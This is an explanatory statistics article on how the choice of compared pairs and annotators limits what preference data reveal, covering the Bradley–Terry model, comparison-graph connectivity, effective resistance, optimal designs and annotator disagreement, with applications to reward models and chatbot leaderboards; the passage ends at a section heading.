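# How the Choice of Pairs and Annotators Limits What Preference Data Can Reveal

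## Scores, annotators and the graph of comparisons

Preference data record which of two things a person chose. For example, a reader might pick the better of two answers to a question, or a taster might pick one of two slices of roast pork. Researchers collect such choices where no instrument measures the quality they care about, and because people often find it easier to compare two things than to score each one. Before collecting any choices, researchers decide which pairs to show, how often, and to whom, and these decisions heavily affect what the data can reveal.

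If a language model has written six responses to one prompt, labelled A to F, and twelve people each make ten choices between two of them, there are 120 choices to divide among fifteen possible pairs. The choices could cover every pair eight times, or only five pairs (A with B, B with C, and so on to F) 24 times each. The designer must also decide whether anyone sees the same pair twice and whether different people see the same pairs. Covering every pair soon takes a lot of work, since *n* responses form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone counted 190 pairs among twenty stimuli and looked for a less laborious procedure.

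An *item* is one of the things being compared, which here is a response but elsewhere might be a chess player or a chatbot. A *judgement* is one annotator's answer to one pair on one occasion. The *comparison graph* has a point for each item and a line between any two items that were compared, weighted by the number of judgements on that pair. Comparing all fifteen pairs joins every point to every other, while the five-pair design produces a chain. The graph doesn't include results, so the designer can draw it before collecting any judgements.

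### From choices to scores

Most analyses suppose that each item has a *latent score*, an unobserved number, and that the difference between two scores predicts how often people choose one item over the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If items *i* and *j* have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

or, in other words, the log-odds of choosing *i* equal the score difference. Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the odds on A are $e^{0.8}$, about 2.23 to 1, and the probability of choosing A is 2.23/3.23, or 0.69. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 0.69. Only differences matter, so the analyst has to fix the zero by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Thurstone's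 variant has the normal curve in place of the logistic one, and according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the two usually give very similar fits.

The model is attractive because it needs few parameters. Six items form fifteen pairs, and the model computes all fifteen choice probabilities from six scores, only five of which are free because the zero point is arbitrary. To do this, it makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, the model implies that they choose A over C at 6 to 1, whether or not anyone ever makes that comparison.

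That assumption lets the model predict choices between items that nobody compared. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 judgements but none between the third and fourth versions. The fitted strengths (the exponentials of the scores, scaled to sum to one) were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They imply that tasters would choose the third version over the fourth with probability 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), about 0.62. The model fitted the five compared pairs well, with a chi-square of 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, which is some reason to trust the 0.62, though no judgement tests it directly.

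Developers of language models use the same formula in training. Annotators choose between two responses to a prompt, and the developers train a *reward model* so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model is typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. Because it computes a score from the text, it can also score responses that no annotator has seen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original language model towards responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that here too the choices fix only differences in score. Chatbot rankings score the models instead of individual responses. Visitors to the website Arena vote between responses from two models whose names they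 cannot see, and Arena's *FAQ* gives Bradley–Terry as the method that turns the votes into a leaderboard.

The study of paired comparisons grew out of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), chess tournaments and taste panels. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone built a scale from the inconsistent answers of a single observer who compares the same weights many times. He then applied the method to a group of people who each judge a pair once, treating their answers as if they came from one observer. He admitted that this was an assumption, but thought it safe for handwriting specimens "if the group is not split in some curious way". A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula, for chess tournaments in which some players had met more often than others. According to the statistician Mark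 Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field was then mostly inactive for some 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, among others, revived it. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, where tasters tire and can manage only a few samples at a time.

### What more data can and cannot cure

Thurstone's proviso about the split group points to a difficulty that no quantity of judgements removes. Statisticians distinguish estimation error from a failure of identification. Estimation error arises because, if sixty people have compared A with B, another sixty would have given a slightly different split. A quantity is *identified*, roughly, if we would know it once we knew the whole population behind the data (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). For preference data, that means imagining the same design repeated without limit, with the same pairs and the same rules about who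 judges them. If two different states of the world would still yield identical records, the design does not identify which of them is true. More data of the same kind reduce estimation error, but fixing a failure of identification requires different data or an assumption.

Which failures matter depends on what the designer wants to learn. The usual aim is to give each item one score, common to all annotators, on a single scale. A designer may also want to know how annotators differ, for instance whether an even split comes from undecided annotators or from two groups with opposite preferences. Some designers want to know whether there is a *cyclic preference*, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce one, because A would have to score higher than itself.

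A small dataset shows how much these aims differ. Suppose 120 people each make one anonymous judgement. Sixty compare A with B, and 40 of them choose A. The other 60 compare B with C, and 40 of them choose B.

These two comparisons are enough to score A, B and C on a common scale. The odds are 2 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so if C is set at zero, B scores 0.69 and A scores 1.39. The model then predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A against C, a probability of 80 per cent. With so few judgements, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 65 to 90 per cent. If 12,000 people answered in the same proportions, it would shrink to between 79 and 81 per cent.

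Now suppose that people actually choose A over C only 33 per cent of the time. None of the 120 judgements, or of the 12,000, would change, because nobody compared A with C. The extra data would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The design identifies a common scale for A, B and C if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but the data it produces can't be used to check whether the model does hold.

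### Disagreement behind the same percentages

We can learn just as little about the annotators from the same 120 judgements. Forty choices of A out of sixty could come from sixty like-minded people, each of whom would choose A two times in three, or equally from a population in which two thirds would always choose A and one third would always choose B.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that would each produce an even split on a single pair. In the first, every annotator wavers and picks either item half the time. In the second, half the annotators always pick A and half always pick B. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice, so each person picks at random. If each annotator judges the pair only once and anonymously, the data look the same in all three cases. Any test that uses only such data to tell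 two of these populations apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Yet each case calls for a different response. A developer might average out the wavering in the first, fit separate scores for the two camps in the second, and let annotators say they have no preference in the third.

Recording who made each judgement, and having each annotator compare every pair, can reveal disagreements that pooled counts hide. Bradley reproduces a small experiment in which two judges compared roasts from pigs raised on three diets, each judge tasting every pair five times. Over the 30 judgements the diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, and anyone who had only these counts would have concluded that diet hardly mattered (a test found no significant difference, with a chi-square of 1.07 on two degrees of freedom). Split by judge, the counts were 1, 7 and 7 for one and 7, 5 and 3 for the other,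 so the diet that the first judge nearly always rejected was the second judge's favourite. A test for disagreement between the judges gives a chi-square of 8.50 on two degrees of freedom. By the usual approximation, which is rough with so few judgements, chance would produce a larger value about 1.4% of the time.

Hidden disagreement can also distort the common scores, so it matters even to a designer with no interest in individual annotators. Suppose 60 per cent of people put A two points above B, while the other 40 per cent put A four points below. The first group chooses A with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.02, so A wins about 54 per cent of judgements. Yet the average score difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4, or −0.4, in favour of B. A population in which everyone put A 0.14 above B would produce the same 54 per cent. This happens because the S-shaped curve flattens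 at its ends, so a strong preference yields only slightly more wins than a fairly strong one.

This is why one judgement per person can fail to reveal which item has the highest average score, however many people take part. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, credit that result to Gölz and colleagues and ask how many repeated judgements would solve the problem. They also note that in Arena's dataset of January 2024, 240,000 votes came from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The average score may not be the right target, however, and a designer who only wants to know which item would win a majority of choices can tell from the 54 per cent.

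### When the choice of pairs decides the ranking

The effect of the choice of pairs is clearest when preferences are cyclic. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 2 to 1. A designer who shows only A with B and B with C will rank A first and C last. Showing only B with C and C with A puts B first and A last, and showing only C with A and A with B puts C first and B last. All three designers have asked the same population and analysed the answers correctly. Only a designer who shows all three pairs equally often gets equal scores, and the model then visibly misfits the data because it predicts even splits where the judgements are 2 to 1.

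Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result of which this is an extreme case. They argue that the records encode a choice probability for each compared pair, whether or not those probabilities come from underlying scores. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the true ones, with each pair's mismatch weighted in proportion to how often the pair appears. If some set of scores fits every compared pair exactly, the weights do not affect which probabilities the fit recovers, given enough data. Otherwise, a pair with 500 judgements has ten times as much weight in determining the scores as one with 50, and a pair that nobody compared has none.

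## Choosing which pairs to compare

Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the choice of pairs determines whether the data can identify the scores and how many judgements it takes to estimate each score difference well. A designer can work out most of this from the comparison graph.

### Connected graphs and finite scores

To put all the items on one scale, the graph must be *connected*, so that one can travel from any item to any other along compared pairs. Imagine that annotators compare A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another, but never an item from one triangle with an item from the other. Adding 5 to the scores of D, E and F would leave every predicted choice unchanged, because each compared pair lies inside a triangle. No number of judgements could then show whether A is better than D. A connected graph removes the problem: as Fang and colleagues explain,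 it identifies all the scores once the analyst has fixed the zero point. Connecting *n* items takes at least *n* − 1 pairs, or five for six responses. (Training data for language models usually fall into many unconnected pieces, since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, and developers rely on the reward model to link the pieces through the text.)

Even if the graph is connected, a finite dataset may not give finite estimates. If A is compared only with B and wins all three comparisons, the likelihood of those results is 0.68 with A two points above B and 0.98 with A five points above. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best, and software that searches for the best fit stops at a large number that depends on its settings.

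The same can happen to a whole group of items. In *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, Bong and Rinaldo (2022) state the exact condition under which maximum-likelihood estimates are unique and finite, and credit it to Zermelo and the mathematician Lester Ford. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if each judgement is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, there must be a path along the arrows from any item to any other (the graph is then *strongly connected*). An item that never loses or never wins breaks the condition. Two triangles joined only by the pair C and D also break it if C wins every time. The estimated gap between the triangles is then infinite, even if every item has both wins and losses.

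More judgements normally cure a failure of Ford's condition, since even a very good item loses eventually, but a disconnected graph needs new pairs.

Many analysts see neither fault because they add a penalty on large scores (ridge regularisation) or a prior distribution that favours scores near zero. The fit then has a single finite solution whatever the outcomes. Suppose an analyst fits A's three wins over B by subtracting $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. The estimated gap is 1.3 if $\lambda$ is 1, 3.0 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 4.8 if $\lambda$ is 0.01, which correspond to a 79, 95 and 99 per cent chance that A wins again. Three wins suggest that A is better, but the size of the estimated gap depends largely on the penalty.

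With the two separate triangles, the penalty is smallest when the scores in each average zero, so the fit gives both triangles the same average score even if every item in one is far better than every item in the other. The output is an ordinary ranked list of six items, with no sign that the two triangles were never compared with each other, so it is worth counting the connected pieces of the graph before fitting anything and checking Ford's condition after collecting the results.

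### Judgements as resistors

How precisely a connected design measures a difference depends partly on how evenly matched the items are, since a foregone conclusion teaches us little. Write $d$ for the score difference between two items, $p$ for the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator chooses the first, and $y$ for the answer, 1 if the annotator does choose it and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one judgement is

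$$y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The log-likelihood of a judgement has slope $y - p$ with respect to $d$, and its second derivative is $-p(1-p)$. The *Fisher information* in the judgement is the expected size of that second derivative, $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item wins nine times in ten. Information from independent judgements adds up, and the reciprocal of the total is approximately the variance of the estimated difference $d$. Sixty judgements on an evenly matched pair give an information of 15, a variance of about 1/15 and a standard error of about 0.26.

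With several items, the information forms a matrix. If $m_{ij}$ is the number of judgements on items *i* and *j*, its entries are

$$I_{ij} = -m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) \quad (i \neq j), \qquad I_{ii} = \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

This matrix is the weighted *Laplacian* of the comparison graph, where each line's weight is its number of judgements times $p(1-p)$. Every row sums to zero because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any $p$.

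Laplacians also describe electrical circuits. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, treats each line of the graph as a resistor whose conductance (the reciprocal of its resistance) is the line's weight. The *effective resistance* between two items is the voltage needed to drive one unit of current from one to the other through the whole network. It equals the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate of their score difference can have. The variance of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches this bound as the number of judgements grows.

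If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the analyst estimates the gap between A and C by adding two independent differences. Their variances add, as electrical resistances do in series. If annotators also compare A with D and D with C, the analyst has a second estimate of the same gap and can average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. The precisions then add, as conductances do in parallel.

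When all the items are closely matched, $p(1-p)$ is about 1/4 for every pair. It is then easiest to count each judgement as a resistor of one unit, so that *m* judgements on a pair have a resistance of 1/*m*, and to bring in the factor of 4 at the end:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{s}_i - \hat{s}_j) \approx 4R_{ij}$$

With 60 judgements between A and B and 60 between B and C, the resistance from A to C is 1/60 + 1/60, or 1/30, and the approximation gives a variance of 0.133. If the choices split 2 to 1 on each pair, $p(1-p)$ is 2/9 and the variance is 0.15, so the approximation is reasonably close for moderately uneven pairs. It is convenient because $R_{ij}$ depends only on the graph, which the designer controls.

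### Fifteen judgements on six items

With 15 judgements available for items A to F, a designer could have annotators judge every pair once. A direct resistor of 1 then connects A and B, along with four two-step routes, one through each of the other items, with a resistance of 2 each. (By symmetry, no current flows between the other four items.) The conductances add up to 1 + 4 × 1/2 = 3, so the resistance between A and B is 1/3, as it is for every other pair. Although annotators compare A with B only once, the design measures the difference as precisely as three direct judgements would.

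A chain from A to F has five links with three judgements each. Each link has a resistance of 1/3, so the total resistance from A to F is 5/3. A star, in which every other item is compared only with A, also has three judgements per link, but any two outer items are two links apart, so the resistance between them is 2/3.

A ring has six links, so 15 judgements average 2.5 per link, which gives each link a resistance of 0.4. Opposite items are connected by two routes with a resistance of 1.2 each, or 0.6 in parallel. Two triangles with two judgements per side leave three of the 15 judgements for a bridge between them. The resistance is 1/3 across each triangle and 1/3 across the bridge, for a total of 1.

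| Design | Largest resistance | Average over all 15 pairs | Chance of finite estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs once | 0.33 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Ring | 0.60 | 0.47 | 51% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0.56 | 24% |
| Two triangles and a bridge | 1.00 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Chain | 1.67 | 0.78 | 24% |

The last column is the chance that the results satisfy Ford's condition if all six items are equally good. For the ring, it assumes that three links have three judgements each and three have two. In a chain, each item must beat each of its neighbours at least once. With three judgements per link, this happens on any one link with probability 3/4, and on all five with probability (3/4)⁵, or 0.24. With so few judgements, the variance formula is only a guide to how the designs compare. With 120 judgements, failures of Ford's condition are very rare among equal items, and every resistance in the table is an eighth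 as large. For two equally good items, a typical 95 per cent interval for the probability of choosing one over the other would then run from 31 to 69 per cent if annotators judged all pairs, and from 14 to 86 per cent if the items were at the two ends of a chain.

In all five designs, the resistance between any two items that annotators compare is 1/3. Foster's theorem, a result about circuits, explains why it can't be lower on average. Multiplying each pair's number of judgements by its resistance and adding the products gives *n* − 1 in any connected graph. Here the sum is 5, which averages 1/3 over the 15 judgements. Rearranging the pairs therefore can't improve the average precision of the direct comparisons, but it can change how well the design measures everything else.

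A chain is reasonable if only the differences between neighbours matter, such as whether each version of a product improves on the last. Two triangles joined by a bridge rank items within each triangle as precisely as the full design does, but compare items across the bridge much less precisely. College football schedules have this structure on a larger scale, since teams play mostly within their own conferences. A ring uses the fewest pairs that still give every item two separate routes to every other, so losing the data for one pair doesn't split the graph.

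The star suits studies with a fixed baseline, especially if new candidates keep arriving, because each new candidate needs to be compared only with the baseline. But a different allocation of the 15 judgements would be more precise, even for comparisons with the baseline. The designer could put two judgements on each of the five baseline pairs and one on each link of a ring through the other five items. The resistance between the baseline and each other item would fall from 0.33 to 0.29, and the largest resistance among the others from 0.67 to 0.53.

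### Balanced and cyclic designs

Statisticians have also looked for systematic ways to leave pairs out. David's *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs* begins with two minimum requirements from the statistician Maurice Kendall. Every item should appear equally often, and the graph should be connected. The chain, the star and the bridged triangles fail the first requirement. Two separate triangles meet it but fail the second.

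David's designs make it easy to meet both. The designer places the items around a circle and compares each one with the item *s* places further on. For six items, a step of 1 gives the ring, a step of 2 gives two separate triangles (A–C–E and B–D–F), and a step of 3 gives the three opposite pairs (A–D, B–E and C–F). The designer combines as many steps as the budget allows. The result is connected if the number of items and the chosen steps have no common factor greater than 1. In a full circuit, every item comes first in one pair and second in another, which helps if annotators tend to favour the item they see first.

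David compares designs by their efficiency, which is the average variance when annotators judge all pairs equally often, divided by the average variance under the design for the same number of judgements. The six-item ring has an efficiency of 0.714. Steps of 1 and 3 use nine pairs and reach 0.926, so leaving out six of the fifteen pairs lowers efficiency by only about 7 per cent. That design splits the items into two groups of three and compares each item with all three in the other group. Steps of 2 and 3 also use nine pairs but reach only 0.887.

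The choice of steps matters more as the number of items grows. With 15 items, the ring's efficiency falls to 0.350. With 30 of the 105 possible pairs, steps of 1 and 2 give an efficiency of 0.649, while steps of 1 and 4 give 0.842 because the longer step provides shortcuts across the circle. A design with more pairs isn't always more efficient. For 12 items, David lists one design with 24 pairs and an efficiency of 0.879, and another with 30 pairs and an efficiency of 0.820.

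### What makes a design optimal

David's measure corresponds to *A-optimality*, which means minimising the average variance. An *E-optimal* design instead minimises the variance of the worst-measured contrast. A contrast can be any weighted comparison, such as the average of A, B and C against the average of D, E and F, scaled so that the squared weights sum to one. E-optimality means maximising the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, called the graph's *algebraic connectivity*. This eigenvalue is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if only a few judgements connect two large groups.

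A *D-optimal* design minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for all the scores by maximising the determinant of the information matrix (with one row and column removed, since the zero point is arbitrary). Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, use Kirchhoff's theorem to write this determinant as a sum over spanning trees, which are sets of *n* − 1 pairs that connect all *n* items. Each term in the sum is the product of the weights of the pairs in one tree.

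For closely matched items, leaving out the common factor of 1/4 per line, the sum is 1,296 for judging every pair once, 586 for the ring, 432 for the bridged triangles and 243 for both the star and the chain. The criteria can rank designs differently. The ring is better than the star on average variance and on the determinant, but the star has the higher algebraic connectivity, 3 compared with 2.5. If all the items are equally good, judging every pair equally often is best on all three criteria.

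When the items are not equally good, the best design depends on their scores, which the designer is trying to estimate. In *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Saturated Optimal Designs for the Bradley–Terry Model*, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) consider four items with scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25 times a common factor. When the factor is zero, the D-optimal design judges all six pairs equally often. A design with five pairs becomes optimal at a factor of about 1.4, one with four pairs at about 2.1 and one with three pairs at about 2.9. As the factor grows without limit, the number of judgements needed when all pairs are judged equally often approaches twice the number the best design needs, because half of them go to the three pairs that the best design leaves out.

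Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment to get rough scores before choosing the main design. A designer who can choose pairs as answers arrive can go further. Otherwise, using all pairs equally is a sensible default. For four items with very unequal scores, a factor-of-two loss in efficiency is tolerable, but by the same reasoning the limit for *n* items is *n*/2. Röttger and colleagues also checked the designs behind two real choice datasets and found that using all possible choice sets equally would have been more D-efficient in both cases.

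Kahle and colleagues also prove that if a D-optimal design uses the fewest possible pairs, it must be a chain, which seems odd given the six-item table. With *n* − 1 pairs the graph has only one spanning tree, so the determinant is the product of the weights and depends on how informative each pair is, not on the shape of the tree. Closely matched pairs are the most informative, and the most closely matched pairs that connect all the items are the best with the second best, the second best with the third, and so on.

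That chain is the best design only if the scores are far enough apart. For evenly spaced items, Kahle and colleagues' condition requires a gap of at least about 1.06 between neighbours, at which the better item wins 74 per cent of the time. In a set of six, the top item would then beat the bottom one in 99.5 per cent of judgements, so comparing them directly would yield almost no information.

The chain still gives a poor estimate of the gap between its two ends, because the variances of all the links add up. The determinant doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the volume of the confidence region, which can be small even when the region is very long in one direction. If differences between distant items matter, it is better to compare each item with more of its neighbours. Chen analyses items in a line, each compared with every item up to *r* places away, and finds that once *r*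 reaches about $\sqrt{n}$, distant items are nearly as easy to compare as close ones. For 100 items in a rough order of quality, that would mean comparing each with the ten on either side.

### Error bounds for large graphs

For hundreds or thousands of items, theorists study how the error grows with the size and shape of the graph. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives the main earlier result, assuming that the scores lie within a known range. It proves that, with *N* judgements on *n* items, no graph or estimation method can guarantee a total squared error of a smaller order than $n^2/N$. Complete graphs and stars achieve that order, as do *expanders*, graphs in which each item has only a few partners but no large group of items is nearly cut off from the rest.

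Chains, rings and pairs of dense clusters joined by a single line do worse. For these, Shah and colleagues could show only that the worst-case error lies between the orders $n^3/N$ and $n^4/N$. They conjectured that the error scales with the sum of the reciprocals of the Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues, which for a chain gives $n^3/N$. Chen's later analysis supports this, since that sum is the total of all the effective resistances divided by *n*. Keeping the same average accuracy when going from 10 items to 100 takes about ten times as many judgements in a well-connected design and about a hundred times as many in a chain.

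These results ignore constant factors, so the star counts as optimal even though, for large *n*, it needs about twice as many judgements as the complete graph to reach the same average variance. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander in which each item has few partners. With 1,000 items there are 499,500 pairs, but an expander with ten partners per item uses only 5,000. One way to build such a graph is to arrange the items in a random ring five times and compare neighbours each time. Every item then appears equally often, the graph is always connected, and it is almost always a good expander.

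A low average error can hide a few badly measured items, and until recently the bounds on individual scores came with awkward conditions, for example that no item should have far more judgements than another. Two papers of October 2026 remove most of these. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, prove that in any connected graph with enough judgements, the largest error in any single score is, with high probability, at most of the order

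$$\frac{\kappa\,(\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the algebraic connectivity, with each line weighted by its number of judgements, and $\kappa$ is *e* raised to the power of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Extra judgements can never reduce $\lambda$, so they can never weaken the guarantee. That sounds obvious, but some earlier bounds got worse when popular pairs received more judgements. The result even covers someone who looks at the first results and then picks further pairs with the aim of spoiling the estimates, provided that the answers themselves still follow the model. If they don't, the extra weight on those pairs can still shift the scores.

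Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for each pair of items separately. For scores within a bounded range, the error in the difference between items *i* and *j* is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{R_{ij} \log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda}$$

The first term justifies using effective resistance as a guide in very uneven graphs. Han and colleagues also show that if each pair meets at most once and the graph is well connected, $R_{ij}$ is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of judgements that involve item *i*. The number of judgements each item has received then matters far more than whether the two items have met. As a rule of thumb for closely matched items, a standard error of *e* on a typical difference requires about $8/e^2$ judgements per item. A standard error of 0.3 requires about 89 judgements per item, or some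 44,500 in total for 1,000 items, because each judgement involves two items.

The second term in the bound is a reason not to rely on resistance alone. Han and colleagues consider two central items that each meet all the others *L* times, while the others never meet one another. If there are 10,000 others and *L* is 100, the resistance between the central items is tiny because 10,000 routes connect them. Han and colleagues work out the case where one central item scores 0.69 above the rest and the other 0.69 below. Their formula gives a random error of only 0.003 in the estimated difference, but also a bias of 0.0075, which adding more items would not reduce. The bias arises because each of the 10,000 others has only 200 judgements, and the small distortions that result are all in the same direction. An ordinary confidence interval, about 0.006 either side of the estimate, would usually miss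 the true value. Collecting more judgements for each intermediate item would reduce the bias.

These bounds contain unspecified constants, so they cannot be used to calculate a sample size. They show which features of a graph matter, but the approximation of four times the resistance is more useful for calculating numbers. Large sparse designs also need enough judgements to satisfy Ford's condition. Bong and Rinaldo prove that the chance of failing to satisfy it is at most $2/\sqrt{n}$ if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix is at least $2 \log n$. For 10,000 closely matched items, this chance is at most 2 per cent if the algebraic connectivity is at least 74, which requires at least 74 judgements per item. The eigenvalue condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer judgements may be enough.

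### When to repeat a pair and when to add a new one

If a graph is already well connected, collecting more judgements on old pairs improves precision about as much as adding new pairs. Yang and Ma analyse a random design for *n* items that includes each pair with a probability of at least *p* and collects *L* judgements on each included pair. Their error bound depends on the product *npL*, so halving the number of pairs and doubling the judgements on each leaves the bound unchanged. An item compared twice with each of 20 others is measured about as precisely as one compared once with each of 40 others.

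Where the graph has a bottleneck, a judgement on a new pair helps far more than another judgement on a pair already compared. In the six-item chain, a sixteenth judgement on the link from A to B would lower the largest resistance only from 1.67 to 1.58. The same judgement on A and F would close the chain into a ring and lower the largest resistance to 0.67. The bridged triangles can be improved without extra judgements. If the three judgements on the bridge go to three different pairs, so that each item is compared with one item in the other triangle, the largest resistance falls from 1 to 0.54.

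In both cases, the next judgement should go to the pair that most increases the determinant in the D-criterion. One more judgement on a pair multiplies the determinant by 1 plus $p(1-p)$ times the current variance of that pair's difference. For closely matched items the multiplier is $1 + R_{ij}$, so the best choice is the pair with the largest resistance. In the chain, repeating a link multiplies the determinant by 4/3, while comparing A with F multiplies it by 8/3. If the items differ a lot, the designer needs rough scores to calculate $p(1-p)$ and avoid pairs whose outcome is almost certain.

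New pairs also make it possible to test the model, which requires more than the *n* − 1 pairs in a chain or star design. Each pair beyond *n* − 1 adds one degree of freedom for checking whether the scores explain the choices. Detecting a misfit also requires enough judgements on each pair, so a small number of judgements spread over very many pairs may reveal little about any one of them.

Repeating a pair makes sense when the study aims to measure the difference between those two items. If annotators have judged every pair among six items once, another judgement between A and B lowers the resistance between them from 0.33 to 0.25, while one between A and C lowers it only to 0.31. Repeats also make sense when new pairs are expensive to prepare, or when only one pair can link two groups of items and a few judgements of that pair might all favour the same item.

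These calculations treat judgements as independent and count them equally, so ten people who each judge a pair once add the same weight to the graph as one person who judges it ten times.

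## Asking the same annotator the same question twice

Counting judgements equally is harmless if every annotator has the same chance of choosing each item. If annotators differ, ten answers from one person provide less information about the population than one answer from each of ten people. But asking the same person twice is the only way to see whether they would choose the same way again, so a designer needs some repeated questions to tell whether people disagree because their preferences differ or because each person's answers vary.

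A pair can split 50 to 50 because every annotator wavers, because two groups firmly prefer opposite responses, or because people with no preference had to choose. Saravanan and colleagues describe all such populations with three numbers. They score a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0. An annotator's *m* is the average score they would give if they could judge the pair afresh many times. The average preference, $\mu$, is the average of *m* over all annotators. The *lasting disagreement*, $\tau$, is the variance of *m* between annotators and runs from 0 to 1. The third number, $\alpha$, is the average chance that an annotator has no preference.

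Single anonymous answers to a forced choice identify only $\mu$. The share of people who choose A is $(1+\mu)/2$ whatever the other two numbers are, provided that people without a preference pick either item with equal probability. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the same answers are compatible with every combination that satisfies

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For example, if 70 per cent of annotators choose A, $\mu$ is 0.4. The lasting disagreement could then be anything from 0, if every annotator has the same 70 per cent chance of choosing A, to 0.84, if 70 per cent always choose A and the rest always choose B. It would fall between these if 40 per cent always chose A and the other 60 per cent had no preference and split evenly.

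### Disagreement between people and within them

Suppose each annotator judges the pair twice, and the two answers are independent draws from that annotator's own probabilities. For a given annotator, the product of the two scores averages $m^2$. Over the whole population, it averages $\mu^2 + \tau$. Subtracting $\mu^2$, the square of the average preference, leaves the lasting disagreement $\tau$, which is therefore the covariance between first and second answers.

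The same result is easier to use as a comparison of two disagreement rates. Let *p* be an annotator's probability of choosing A, and write E for an average over annotators. One annotator's two answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, while answers from two different annotators differ with probability $2\,\text{E}[p]\,(1-\text{E}[p])$. Subtracting the average of the first from the second gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\left(\text{E}[p^2] - \text{E}[p]^2\right) = 2\,\text{Var}(p) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

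The last step holds because $m = 2p - 1$, so the variance of *m* is four times that of *p*.

If half the annotators choose A 80 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 20 per cent of the time, two different annotators picked at random disagree 50 per cent of the time. One annotator asked twice gives different answers 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The gap is 18 points, so lasting differences between annotators account for 36 per cent (18/50) of the disagreement.

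| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator's two answers differ | Lasting disagreement | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| No preference, forced to choose | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Half choose A 80% of the time, half 20% | 50% | 32% | 0.36 | 0% |

Thurstone took one answer from each member of a group and treated the answers as if one observer had given them all. For a pair, this is exactly right only if annotators disagree with their own earlier answers as often as they disagree with each other.

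One repeat per person gives the size of the lasting disagreement but not its shape. A value of 0.36 with an even split could also come from a population in which 18 per cent always choose A, 18 per cent always choose B and everyone else wavers. A third answer from each person wouldn't help, because 52 per cent of annotators would give the same answer all three times in either population. With four answers each, the unanimous shares would be 41 and 44 per cent, and it would take thousands of people to detect such a small difference reliably. (An annotator's answers to other pairs can also provide evidence about camps.)

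Lasting disagreement also determines how much repeats help in estimating the population's choices. In the 80–20 example, the average of ten scores from one annotator has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64/10, or 0.424. The average of one score from each of ten people has a variance of 0.1. Ten answers from one annotator therefore give about as much precision as single answers from 2.4 people, and an analyst who treats them as answers from ten people will report intervals that are much too narrow.

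### How many repeats it takes

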